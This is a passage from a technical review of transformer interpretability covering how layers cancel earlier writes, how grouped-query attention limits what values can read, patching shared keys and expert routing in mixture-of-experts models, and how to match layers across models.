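The second block appears to respond directly to the first. When Patrawala and colleagues increased the first block's write to the stream, the second block opposed it more strongly, and less strongly when they reduced it. In Llama 3.1 8B, their main test model, the next block almost completely reversed some of the strongest components of the previous write and amplified others by about half. They suggest that one layer writes several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context, though they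 did not test this directly.

Two explanations based on normalisation could each account for layers cancelling earlier writes in some models, but neither explains where the cancellation occurs. In a pre-norm model, the residual stream tends to grow, so layers might cancel old writes to limit its size. In an output-normalised model, a sublayer has to write at nearly full length even when it has little to add, so the next layer might have to remove some of what it wrote.

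Patrawala and colleagues found that layers undo each other's work in Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2, which are pre-norm, and also in Gemma and OLMo. Their experiments include Gemma 2 2B and two sizes of OLMo 2, which normalise each sublayer's output. GPT-2, which is also pre-norm, and Microsoft's Phi models don't show the effect. Output normalisation is therefore neither necessary for the effect nor enough to prevent it, but the placement of normalisation could still influence its strength.

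The OLMo family offers the closest comparison, because the first OLMo normalises each sublayer's input and OLMo 2 normalises its output. In both, the opposition between neighbouring blocks was absent at first and developed during pretraining. In OLMo 7B, no consistent pattern had appeared after 5% of training, but the opposition was visible in the middle layers after 21%. The two generations also differ in training data, tokeniser and use of QK-norm, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of normalising outputs instead of inputs.

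Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout may explain the exceptions, since GPT-2 and Phi-3 both apply it after their sublayers. They did not test this by training models with and without dropout. Lad and colleagues also suspected that dropout made GPT-2 more robust to deleted layers, so it may deserve a controlled test.

Vicidomini found a more specific example of the same behaviour while looking for a direction in the stream that separates true from false statements. MLPs often wrote against this direction just after the layer where it was clearest. In OLMo-2-1B, the direction scored 0.555 three blocks after that layer, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. When Vicidomini switched off the MLPs in those three blocks and refitted the direction, the score rose to 0.664. This fits Patrawala and colleagues' finding that MLPs do most of the correction.

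A narrower intervention removed only the component of each MLP's write along the truth direction. This improved readability in 17 of 18 tests on six models, including Gemma 2 2B and OLMo-2-1B. The average gain was only 0.014, so direct cancellation explains little of the decline after the peak. Removing a random direction had almost no effect.

In the output-normalised models, truth was easiest to read 46% of the way through Gemma 2 2B and 56% of the way through OLMo-2-1B. Both depths were within the other models' range of 36% to 63%. The two Llama 3.2 models differed by 14 percentage points, even though they share a developer and a pre-norm design.

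## What changes when attention heads share keys and values?

In grouped-query attention (GQA), several heads share one key and one value for each token, so a layer can read less from each token's residual stream, and the heads that share are no longer fully independent. Every head still adds its own vector to the stream, so the stream's form is unchanged.

In most recent open models, attention heads share keys and values. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) lists the attention type of 19 models, based on their configuration files. Seventeen use grouped-query attention (GQA), and only one uses multi-head attention, as GPT-2 does.

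### Why heads share keys and values

When a model generates text, it caches the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, but it has to load the whole cache from memory for every new token. Shazeer (2019), in *Fast Transformer Decoding*, argued that this loading can limit the speed of generation more than the arithmetic does. He proposed multi-query attention, in which the heads of a layer keep separate queries but share one key and one value per token.

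Shazeer tested shared keys and values on a translation model with eight heads per layer. One generation step took 47 milliseconds with multi-head attention and 3.9 milliseconds with multi-query attention, while the BLEU score fell only from 26.7 to 26.5. Training time barely changed, because a model in training processes all tokens of a text at once.

Multi-query attention can reduce quality and make training unstable. Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023), in *GQA*, therefore proposed a compromise that divides the query heads into groups and gives each group one key head and one value head. With a single group, this is multi-query attention. With as many groups as heads, it is multi-head attention. They compared all three designs in T5 XXL, a large Google model:

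| Attention | Seconds per sample | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-head | 1.51 | 47.2 |
| Grouped-query, 8 groups | 0.28 | 47.1 |
| Multi-query | 0.24 | 46.6 |

Mistral 7B shows how much memory GQA saves. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023), in *Mistral 7B*, give it 32 layers, a stream of 4,096 numbers, and 32 query heads per layer with 128 numbers each. It has only 8 key heads and 8 value heads per layer, so four query heads share each pair. For every token, a layer stores 2 × 8 × 128 = 2,048 numbers, and the whole model stores 65,536. At two bytes per number, that is 128 KB per token, or 512 MB for the 4,096 tokens that Mistral 7B can attend to at once. With 32 key and value heads, it would be 2 GB. (The same arithmetic gives 4 GB for 64 texts of 512 tokens, which matches a figure in *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization* (2025).)

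### What a layer can read from one token

Consider one group of four heads in Mistral 7B. Write zₛ for the normalised stream at an earlier token s, V for the group's shared value matrix, and O₁ to O₄ for the heads' output matrices. The attention weight that head i gives to token s is wᵢₛ. The group then adds this vector to the current token's stream:

Σₛ (w₁ₛO₁ + w₂ₛO₂ + w₃ₛO₃ + w₄ₛO₄) V zₛ

Each of the four heads in a group has its own query, and therefore its own attention weights, as well as its own output matrix. But everything they copy from token s passes through the shared matrix V, which reduces it to 128 numbers. The layer has eight groups, so it can carry at most 8 × 128 = 1,024 dimensions from each source token. With 32 separate value matrices, the limit would be 32 × 128 = 4,096, the full width of the residual stream.

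The values in this layer therefore leave out at least 3,072 dimensions of the stream at token s. Some of these dimensions can still affect where the heads attend, because the keys can read up to 1,024 dimensions of their own. At least 2,048 dimensions remain that neither keys nor values can read, and these can influence other tokens in this layer only by changing σ, the normalisation scale.

This limit applies only to what attention takes from other tokens. The 32 queries can still read all 4,096 dimensions at the current token, and so can the MLP. Sharing values doesn't limit attention's output to 1,024 dimensions either. If the four heads in a group attend to different tokens, they collect four different mixtures of values, and their separate output matrices can write these in different directions.

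The limit varies a good deal between models. The table uses the head counts from Jiang and colleagues, *Positions Are Not Facts* and, for Qwen2.5-32B, *Reviser* (2026). (Qwen is a model family from Alibaba.)

| Model | Stream width | Query heads | Value heads | Dimensions read per token | Share of stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest | 768 | 12 | 12 | 768 | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3,072 | 24 | 8 | 1,024 | 33% |
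| Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 32 | 8 | 1,024 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5,120 | 40 | 8 | 1,024 | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 12 | 2 | 256 | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 28 | 4 | 512 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,048 | 16 | 2 | 256 | 13% |

These are upper limits. A trained multi-head layer may also ignore many directions, but the design doesn't force it to.

This limit increases the difference between what a probe can read from a layer and what the model can use. Suppose a probe finds a property of a name in Mistral 7B's stream after block 10. The probe can read any direction, but the values in block 11 can read only a quarter of the dimensions. If the property lies outside them, block 11's values can't carry it to a later token. A later block might, because its value matrices are different, and four blocks together could read all 4,096 dimensions. An MLP could also copy the property into a direction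 that the next value matrices read. So a property could be readable at one layer but start to affect other tokens only several layers later.

Attention can probably still copy most single properties of a token. In Mistral 7B, a layer's value matrices read 1,024 dimensions of the stream, and a random direction has on average a quarter of its squared length, or about half its length, inside them. The values would therefore carry a weaker version of the property. Training can also move information that later tokens need into the dimensions that the value matrices read. The limit should matter more when attention has to copy many unrelated properties of a token at once. Researchers can check a particular case by measuring how much of a probe's direction lies in the space that the next layer's value matrices read.

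### Patching a shared key or value

Removing one head's output still works as it does in GPT-2. As *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) points out, setting it to zero leaves the other heads' contributions alone. (Gemma 2 is an exception because of its output normalisation.)

Patching a key or a value is different, because it changes every head in the group:

| Patched vector | Heads directly affected in GPT-2 | Heads directly affected in Mistral 7B |
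|---|---|---|
| Query | 1 | 1 |
| Key | 1 | 4 |
| Value | 1 | 4 |
| Head output | 1 | 1 |

Software can hide this difference by copying the shared keys and values so that each query head appears to have its own. Researchers sometimes do the same with the weights. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) does this for Qwen2-0.5B, which has 14 query heads but only 2 key-value heads per layer. It repeats the shared matrices, then analyses the model as if it used standard multi-head attention.

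Copying the shared keys and values to each head gives the correct output, but it can mislead in two ways. First, any method that compares heads by their key or value matrices will show heads in the same group as identical, which is a result of the design, not of training. Second, patching one copy changes a single head. No change to the residual stream could do this in the actual model, because all heads in the group receive the same key. Such a patch can help separate the heads' roles, but it isn't comparable to patching a key in GPT-2.

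### Patching whole groups in Mistral 7B

*A Implies B* (2024) examines how Mistral 7B and two Gemma 2 models solve small logic problems. A typical problem consists of two rules ("A or B implies C" and "D implies E"), some facts ("A is true", "B is false", "D is true"), and a question about the truth value of C. The model has to find the relevant rule and fact, then begin its answer with the right letter.

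The researchers changed the question from C to E, which changes the correct first letter, and patched individual heads by copying their outputs from one run into the other. This test might miss some heads that contributed to the answer in Mistral 7B, where each group of four heads shares keys and values. If the heads in a group do similar work, the other three can preserve the answer when one is patched. The researchers therefore also patched all four heads of each group together.

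This revealed a group in layer 9, heads 24 to 27 (counting layers and heads from 0), that patching single heads had not clearly identified. Heads 25 and 26 had shown weak effects on their own, but both attended mainly to the rule the question was about, so the researchers added them to their list of relevant heads.

The final list had 14 of the model's 1,024 heads. Some locate the rule, some carry this information to the end of the prompt, some process the facts, and some pick the answer. To check the list, the researchers let these 14 heads respond normally and froze the others at the values they had on a prompt with a different question. The model kept 98% of its usual preference for the correct letter.

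The list suggests that heads in a group tend to work together. It contains seven pairs of heads from the same layer, and in four of them both heads belong to the same group. If the relevant heads were spread randomly within each layer, we would expect fewer than one such pair (7 × 3/31 ≈ 0.7). In all four pairs, the two heads also have the same role. Group patching helped to find one of these pairs, so it should not count as independent evidence, but three of the remaining six is still far more than we would expect by chance. However, this is a small sample from one task.

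It is less certain that sharing causes the masking. Patching any four heads usually has a larger effect than patching one, and heads can also compensate for each other in multi-head models. A fair test would compare patching each group with patching four heads from different groups in the same layer.

The researchers also patched the shared keys directly. They swapped the order of the two rules, which leaves the correct answer unchanged, and copied the keys from the swapped prompt into the original run. Heads that locate a rule by its key should then attend to the wrong position. Patching three of the keys hurt the model's performance most, and all five rule-locating heads on the list use one of those three.

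Patching a fourth key, in layer 15, also increased the model's error, although none of the four heads that share it had stood out in the earlier patching test. These heads attended to the relevant rule, but less accurately. Patching a shared key can evidently detect contributions spread over several heads. But it can't identify which of the four heads contributed, so the researchers also looked at attention patterns and patched single heads. The problem is smaller in Gemma 2 9B, where only two heads share each key.

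### Do single heads matter less under GQA?

Usama and Chang (2026) make a much stronger claim about GQA in *Convergence Without Understanding*, a paper mainly about how similar the layers of different models are. They argue that findings from multi-head models may not transfer to models with GQA. Their evidence comes from six models. They set the output of one head at a time to zero, at three depths per model, and counted how many of 30 correct answers changed. For each model, they report the head with the largest effect.

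Removing this head changed 43% to 63% of the answers in the four models that the researchers label multi-head, and 20% in the two that they label GQA. They conclude that the two designs distribute computation differently.

At least two of the labels, those for Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B, are wrong. *Positions Are Not Facts* lists 12 query heads for the first and 16 for the second, with 2 key-value heads in each. The Qwen team's *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (2025) also describes GQA as part of the Qwen2.5 architecture. Gemma 1 2B is probably a multi-query model, which would make it the most extreme case of sharing. Usama and Chang call Hugging Face's SmolLM2-1.7B multi-head, but *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (2025) describes all three sizes of SmolLM2 as using GQA.

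| Model | Label in the study | Attention type after checking | Largest effect of one head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | multi-head | grouped-query (12 query heads, 2 key-value heads) | 63.3% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | multi-head | disputed | 46.7% |
| Gemma 1 2B | multi-head | probably multi-query | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | multi-head | grouped-query (16 and 2) | 43.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | grouped-query | grouped-query | 20.0% |
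| Llama 3.2 3B | grouped-query | grouped-query (24 and 8) | 20.0% |

With the Qwen labels corrected, the contrast disappears. The four GQA models average 37% and range from 20% to 63%, the highest value in the study. If SmolLM2 is multi-head and Gemma 1 is multi-query, SmolLM2 is the only multi-head model left, and its 46.7% is well within the GQA range. If SmolLM2 also uses GQA, the study contains no multi-head model.

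In these three models, more sharing doesn't go with smaller effects. Llama 3.2 3B has three query heads for each key-value head and a maximum effect of 20%. The two Qwen models have six and eight, with maximum effects of 63% and 43%. Three models are too few to establish that more sharing goes with larger effects.

The measurements would be weak evidence even if the labels were correct. The rates of 20% and 43.3% represent 6 and 13 of 30 problems. The two Qwen models have the same type of attention but differ by 20 points, almost as much as the 23 points between the two labelled groups. Usama and Chang tested only three depths per model, so the most important head could be in a layer they didn't test. One head is also a larger share of a layer in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 12 heads per layer, than in Llama 3.2 3B, which has 24. In Gemma 2, removing a head also rescales the others.

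*Negative Before Positive* (2026) has a similar problem. It tests whether a result about positive and negative emotion holds across attention types by comparing Llama 3.2 1B, which it calls multi-head, with two Qwen2.5 models. But Llama 3.2 1B has 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads, according to *Global Ranks Survive, Selected Heads Shift* (2026), so all three models use GQA. Checking the number of key-value heads in a model's configuration file would prevent this mistake.

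### Redundancy among heads

GQA could still make a model depend more or less on single heads. Heads in a group read the same values, so if two of them attend to the same tokens, one can more easily replace the other, which would make each head less important. But a layer with 8 value matrices has fewer chances to read the same information twice than a layer with 32, so there may be fewer copies of that information elsewhere in the layer.

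Multi-head models have many redundant heads even without sharing keys and values. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) reports that when heads were removed one at a time from a translation model's encoder, only 8 of the 96 removals changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount, and 4 of those improved it. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, reports that such experiments consistently find substantial redundancy. If most heads in a GQA model are dispensable, sharing may therefore not be the reason.

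The largest effect of removing a single head is also a poor measure of how much a model depends on its heads. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) identified heads that favour prior knowledge over what the image shows in models that process both images and text, then removed them one at a time and all together. In Qwen-VL 7B, 85.5% of the answers that changed when all these heads were removed together did not change when any one was removed alone. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the combined effect. The two models differ in size, training and design, so the comparison can't show what caused the difference.

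To isolate the effect of sharing, researchers would have to train models that differ only in their number of key-value heads, then remove single heads and whole groups from each. *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture* (2025) covers part of the training step by comparing different degrees of sharing in models of 80, 145 and 297 million parameters, with parameter count and stream width fixed at each size. But it measures training loss, not the effect of removing heads. It also holds the total number of query and key-value heads constant, so a model with fewer key-value heads has more query heads, and each one is a smaller part of its layer. A test of redundancy would have to keep the number of query heads fixed and adjust the size of the MLP instead, as Shazeer did when comparing multi-head with multi-query attention.

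## What changes when a router picks the MLP for each token?

In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, each block has several MLPs, called experts, instead of one, and a router selects a few of them for each token. The model therefore applies different matrices to different tokens, whereas heads that share keys and values still apply the same matrices to every token. Researchers call models without a router, such as GPT-2 and Llama 3, *dense*.

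Developers use experts to add parameters without adding much computation. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for any one token.

### From scores to a weighted sum

A dense block would pass the normalised midpoint, z = Norm(mₗ), to its MLP. An MoE block with experts E₁ to E_N processes z in four steps. Fedus, Dean and Zoph (2022), in *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning*, trace the procedure to work from 2017.

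1. The router is a matrix R with one row per expert. It multiplies z to give each expert a score: s = Rz.
2. The block keeps the k experts with the highest scores and ignores the others.
3. It converts the scores of these k experts into weights that sum to one: gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), where j runs over the selected experts.
4. It runs the selected experts on z and adds the weighted sum of their outputs to the stream: xₗ = mₗ + Σᵢ gᵢEᵢ(z).

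Some models compute the weights over all N experts in step 3, so the selected experts' weights sum to less than one. Others, including several from DeepSeek, add *shared experts*, which process every token regardless of the router. During training, developers usually penalise uneven use of the experts, because the router might otherwise send nearly all tokens to a few of them.

In 2022, Fedus and colleagues wrote that the most common approach was to replace every other MLP with experts. Mixtral and Qwen3-30B-A3B instead have experts in every block. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) call MoE the dominant choice for scaling language models. The expert counts in the table come from *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (Lu, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) and *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026). The last column is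 the number of different sets of experts a router could select.

| Model | Developer | Blocks | Experts per block | Selected per token | Possible sets per block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | Mistral AI | 32 | 8 | 2 | 28 |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | 24 | 32 | 4 | 35,960 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | Allen Institute for AI | 16 | 64 | 8 | 4.4 billion |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Alibaba | 48 | 128 | 8 | 1.4 trillion |

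### What the layer-l activation contains

The residual stream is still a plain sum and the only connection between blocks, so researchers can apply the logit lens, train a probe on xₗ or patch the whole stream as they would in a dense pre-norm model. They can also split an MLP write further, into the weighted outputs of the selected experts, since the other experts contribute zero.

Two tokens at the same layer may have passed through different weights. Each block of Qwen3-30B-A3B sends a token to 8 of its 128 experts, so after ten blocks a token has used 80 of 1,280. If the router chose at random, two tokens would share half an expert per block on average (8 × 8 / 128). Real routers tend to send similar tokens to the same experts, so the overlap depends on which tokens we compare. A direction that a researcher finds in activations on computer code may come largely from experts that rarely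 process prose. It may still work for prose, because all experts write to the same residual stream and later attention heads read every token with the same matrices, but this needs testing.

A neuron's number also doesn't identify it unless we know its expert. Neuron 300 in expert 12 has different weights from neuron 300 in expert 90, and it has no activation for tokens that the router doesn't send to expert 12. Researchers have to decide whether to count these missing activations as zeros or leave them out. Suppose a neuron's activation averages 2.0 on the tokens that reach its expert, and the expert receives 6.25% of all tokens, the average per expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The neuron's mean activation is 2.0 if we leave out the missing values and 0.125 if we count them as zeros.

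Finally, the stream now helps determine which weights the model applies to it. The router in block l + 1 reads xₗ plus what attention has just added. In Qwen3-30B-A3B the router has 128 rows, so it can read at most 128 dimensions of this sum. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, use this limit to split the activation into a part that affects routing and a part the router can't read. Across six MoE models, they found that information about language, token identity and position was mostly in the part the router can't read. The part that affects routing changed from layer to layer.

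If the router has no bias term, an edit in directions that it can't read therefore leaves the selection in that block unchanged. The edit can still change the length of the stream, and with it the σ in the normalisation step, but this multiplies all scores by the same factor. Their order stays the same, though the weights gᵢ become more or less even. Routers in later blocks read other directions, so the edit may change their selections.

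### When a small edit swaps an expert

In a dense model, a small change to the residual stream produces a small change in the next MLP's output. In an MoE model, a small change can also switch the token to a different expert, which makes the output jump.

Suppose a block has three experts with scores 2.00, 1.00 and 0.98, and k is 2. The block selects the first two. Since exp(2.00) = 7.39 and exp(1.00) = 2.72, the weights are

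g₁ = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73 and g₂ = 2.72 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.27

A researcher now adds a steering vector that raises the third score by 0.05, to 1.03, and leaves the other two unchanged. The third expert overtakes the second:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before the edit | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Weight before the edit | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0% |
| Score after the edit | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
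| Weight after the edit | 72.5% | 0% | 27.5% |

The edit replaced an expert that contributed about 27% of the output. The block's output changes by 49% of its original length if the three experts' outputs are equally long and at right angles to one another, but it barely changes if experts 2 and 3 compute nearly the same thing. Raising the third score by 0.01 would not have changed the selection or the weights.

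*Coarse-Graining Recursive Expert Computation* (2026) proves that the router selects the same experts if every score changes by less than half the gap between the lowest selected score and the highest rejected one. The gap here is 0.02, so the limit is 0.01. The limit is half the gap because the selected score could fall while the rejected one rises.

The jump is usually smaller when a model selects more experts, because a small edit normally replaces the one with the lowest weight. *SAE Interprets MoE* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average weight falls from 23.1% for the top expert to 7.4% for the eighth. A typical swap there would so replace about 7% of the total weight. But an edit to an early layer also affects the routers in all later blocks, and each of them could swap an expert too.

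How often a small change swaps a token's expert depends on the router. *L2R* (2026) tested several router designs by adding the same small amount of random noise to the router's input. The top expert stayed the same for 67% of tokens in one design and 98% in another. Routing stability measured in one MoE model may therefore not predict stability in another.

Swaps can also do substantial damage. *Detecting a Route Flip Is Easier Than Knowing Whether to Fix It* (2026) examined OLMoE after quantisation, which stores numbers at lower precision and so slightly disturbs the model's activations. Changed routes accounted for 31% of the damage at the reference strength. This share rose to 58% when the disturbance was about five times as strong, then fell slightly at higher strengths. These figures are for rounding errors and may not apply to steering vectors.

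Researchers who steer or patch an MoE model should therefore record which experts the router selects before and after the intervention. They can also repeat the experiment with the original experts held fixed. If the effect disappears, it depended on the change of experts. Testing several steering strengths is useful too, because the effect may change abruptly between two of them. Gradient-based estimates would miss such a change, because the gradient describes only what happens while the selected experts stay the same.

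### What a single expert does

Three studies from 2026 found that experts do not specialise in broad areas such as biology or translation. Researchers had hoped that each expert would have one recognisable job, because the router divides tokens among experts. The studies differ on how much the tokens or functions assigned to one expert have in common.

Herbst and colleagues argue that the whole expert is a useful unit of analysis. For each expert, they found the 20 text passages in which it wrote most strongly to the stream, measured as the length of its output times its weight. They gave a language model these passages and the tokens the expert promoted, and asked for a one-sentence description. A language model then used the description to separate ten passages where the expert was active from ten where it was not.

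They scored the result with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted matches that are correct with the share of true matches found. In the layers they tested in OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Baidu's ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, most experts scored above 0.8. The descriptions were often narrow. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in LaTeX (a typesetting language), and another completes chemical names such as "glutamine".

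The researchers also wrote new sentences in which a given expert should promote a particular word. In most cases, that expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the word. OLMoE selects only eight experts per token, so this mainly shows that the router selected the expected expert. That is still informative, since random selection would include that expert only 12.5% of the time. The control is weaker because the expert was left out in 80% of cases on sentences written for other experts, while random selection would leave it out in 87.5%.

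Lasy and colleagues conclude that most experts serve several unrelated purposes. Their method, RouterInterp, uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Many of these directions, called features, respond to something recognisable. For each expert, RouterInterp selects the 45 features that most raise the expert's score above the threshold for selection. A language model then receives passages in which each feature is active, some routed to the expert and some not, and describes when the router selects that expert.

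In gpt-oss-20b, one expert had features for C/C++ preprocessor directives and for spices and herbs. To measure this variety, the researchers grouped the features' descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning and counted how many clusters each expert's top 20 features covered. Features on a single topic would cover one cluster, and random features would cover about 16.6. Experts averaged 11.3 clusters in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE, so their features were somewhat related but far from a single topic. The method may exaggerate the variety because it assigns each feature to only one expert, even when several respond to it.

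RouterInterp's descriptions reached an average F1 of 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE, compared with 0.30 and 0.34 for lists of the tokens that most often go to each expert. The descriptions are clearly better than the lists, but they still miss much of what determines routing.

Zhuo and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, but trained them on the experts' combined output instead of using features to predict the router's choices. Because that output is a weighted sum over the selected experts, they could calculate exactly how much each one contributes to a feature's activation. They did this for three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, using 1.5 billion tokens.

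They found that a few experts usually supply most of a feature's activation. In layer 30, the expert that contributed most supplied 51% of a feature's activation on average, although the highest-weighted expert had only 23% of the weight. In each of the three layers, more than half of the features had exactly one expert that supplied at least a fifth of their activation, averaged over the text.

In layer 30, 86.7% of the sampled features that expert 50 dominates in this sense concerned Java, compared with 1.9% for the other experts. For expert 57, 78.6% concerned front-end web development, compared with 3.5%. Other experts specialised in geometry or in arithmetic and polynomials. These are selected examples, and expert 72 combined two unrelated themes, algorithms and physical fitness.

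### Why the scores disagree

The clearest conflict is over OLMoE, which Herbst and colleagues and Lasy and colleagues both studied. When Lasy and colleagues ran Herbst and colleagues' method in their own evaluation, it averaged an F1 of 0.31 on OLMoE, worse than the simple token lists. For 19% of experts, the descriptions were so narrow that they scored zero.

Much of the difference comes from the evaluations. Herbst and colleagues used equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so always answering "active" would score an F1 of 0.67. Lasy and colleagues used 15 positive and 85 negative examples, so the same answer would score 0.26. They also applied a stricter standard for a match. An F1 of 0.8 in one study and 0.6 in the other therefore doesn't show which method describes experts better.

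The two evaluations also measure different things. Herbst and colleagues drew their positive examples from passages where the expert writes most strongly, while Lasy and colleagues included any passage with a token routed to the expert. An expert could write strongly for one narrow purpose and still process many other tokens.

This probably happens often, given how many tokens each expert receives. If the router spreads tokens evenly, each OLMoE expert processes 12.5% of them. Closing LaTeX brackets make up a smaller share of ordinary text than that, so this expert must also process other things.

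The results for Qwen3-30B-A3B fit the same explanation. The 86.7% for Java is a share of features, not of tokens, and a rare feature counts as much as a common one. Most of the tokens routed to the Java expert could therefore come from other text. The results may also differ because Qwen3-30B-A3B divides its tokens among 128 experts per block, which leaves room for narrower roles than the 32 in gpt-oss-20b.

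| Study | Models | What the description or measure covers | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbst and colleagues | OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B, ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B | passages with the strongest writes | F1 above 0.8 for most experts |
| Lasy and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b, OLMoE | tokens that the router sends to the expert | F1 of 0.49 and 0.60 |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | features to which the expert contributes | over half of features have one dominant expert |

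*What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) cites work arguing that some apparent specialisation simply reflects the geometry of the activations. Similar tokens have similar vectors, so even an arbitrary router would tend to send them to the same experts. This is a serious problem for studies that only count which tokens reach an expert. It matters less for measurements of an expert's output, though experts could learn different functions simply because they receive different tokens.

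### One expert or a combination

Lu and colleagues tested whether the effect of patching an MoE layer comes from one expert. They used factual statements from the collection Meng and colleagues built for their work on GPT-2 XL, and again added noise to the subject. Then they restored the output of one MoE layer at the last token and measured how far the model's preference moved back towards the correct answer. They used 128 facts to choose a layer and an expert, and another 128 to test them.

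An experiment on Qwen3-30B-A3B focused on expert 69 in layer 44. Restoring that expert's contribution alone produced 51% of the effect of restoring the whole layer. It also helped more than restoring the other experts active in that layer.

In Mixtral, the chosen expert in layer 19 helped less than the other active expert. But the pair selected by the router restored the answer better than other pairs on average, so the effect came from the combination. A patching result for a whole MoE layer therefore doesn't show that one expert is responsible, even in a model that selects only two.

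These effects are at the last token, with the selected experts held fixed, so they are not directly comparable with the early MLP effects that Meng and colleagues found at the subject in GPT-2 XL. Lu and colleagues also warn that their two models differ in training, tokeniser and the facts that passed their filters, so the number of experts may not explain the contrast.

Ye and colleagues suggest looking at a token's path through the experts of several layers. They found that individual experts served mixed purposes, while paths grouped tokens by function. A colon takes one path in a time such as "10:30" and another before a type in code. Since one expert can take part in many paths, each expert could have a broad role while the model as a whole still processes tokens precisely. This also makes a claim about a single layer less complete, because the meaning of one selection may depend on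 those before and after it.

### Comparisons with dense models

No published experiment seems to test whether steering vectors, activation patching or probes on the residual stream behave differently in dense and MoE models of the same family. The closest comparison is by Herbst and colleagues, who trained probes on neurons in OLMoE-1B-7B and the dense OLMo-7B.

One study tested how well a probe could detect each of 58 concepts, such as a part of speech or a type of code, using between 1 and 64 neurons. With a single neuron, probes did much better on OLMoE than on OLMo-7B, even though OLMo-7B uses about seven times as many parameters per token. The researchers conclude that neurons inside experts are less likely to respond to several unrelated concepts. When they compared 12 models, this advantage was larger when the router selected a smaller share of the experts.

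However, the method may favour MoE models. For each concept, the researchers reported the best expert in any layer. OLMoE has 1,024 experts, while OLMo-7B has only 32 MLPs, so a high score by chance is more likely in OLMoE.

They also tested each expert only on tokens the router sent to it. They balanced positive and negative examples before routing, but an expert could still receive more of one than the other. If nine-tenths of an expert's tokens were positive, always answering "yes" would give an F1 score of 0.95. A fairer test would rebalance the examples for each expert, choose the best expert on separate data, and also report results for tokens the router doesn't send to that expert.

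OLMoE and OLMo-7B were also trained on different data. Even without these problems, the comparison would be evidence about neurons inside an MLP, not about the layer-l activation. A concept can be easy to read from one neuron in one expert and still be spread across many directions in the residual stream.

*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) trained a shared dictionary of features on activations from MoE and dense models. The dictionary explained about 87% of the variation in the activations, and fewer features were specific to the MoE model than to the dense one. A large shared dictionary is some reason to think directions could have counterparts in both designs, but the study didn't test whether steering or patching gives the same results in both.

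*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared gpt-oss-20b with a dense model from another family, so architecture is only one of many differences between them. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026) made a more controlled comparison by training models with the same amount of computation per token. In a pilot, its MoE model, which was designed to be interpretable, scored 0.257 on a measure of how interpretable single coordinates are, while the dense model scored 0.033. However, the dense model predicted text slightly better, and the results may not apply to ordinary MoE models.

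*RARE* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering vectors adjusted to leave routing unchanged raised average accuracy on a truthfulness test from 41.0% to 58.6% across six MoE models. It doesn't compare any of these models with a dense model of the same family. Lu and colleagues state that their patching study has no dense baseline either.

A direct test would compare a dense and an MoE model with the same tokeniser and training data. Researchers could create this pair by converting a copy of a dense model into an MoE model, then training both further on the same data. They could apply the same probe, steering vector or patch to both, then repeat the interventions on the MoE model with its selected experts held fixed. If this removed a difference between the two models, the difference would have come from a change in which experts were selected. Any remaining difference would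 have to come from what the experts compute or how the model represents the information.

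## Which layer of one model corresponds to a layer of another?

A dense model and an MoE copy of it have the same number of blocks, so researchers can compare layer 10 of one with layer 10 of the other. Most pairs of models differ in the number of blocks or in what a block does, so researchers need a rule for pairing layers. They can count blocks, look for the layer where a particular property appears, compare activations, or train a map between the models.

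### Counting blocks

Suppose a finding concerns layer 14 of GPT-J, which has 28 parallel blocks, and we want to test it in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 sequential ones. Four ways of counting give four different answers:

| Rule | What the two layers have in common | Layer in Llama | Fractional depth in Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successive steps | up to 14 sublayers in a row | 7 | 22% |
| Layer number | 14 blocks so far | 14 | 44% |
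| Fractional depth | half of all blocks | 16 | 50% |
| Distance from the end | 14 blocks to go | 18 | 56% |

The answers span 11 layers, a third of the model.

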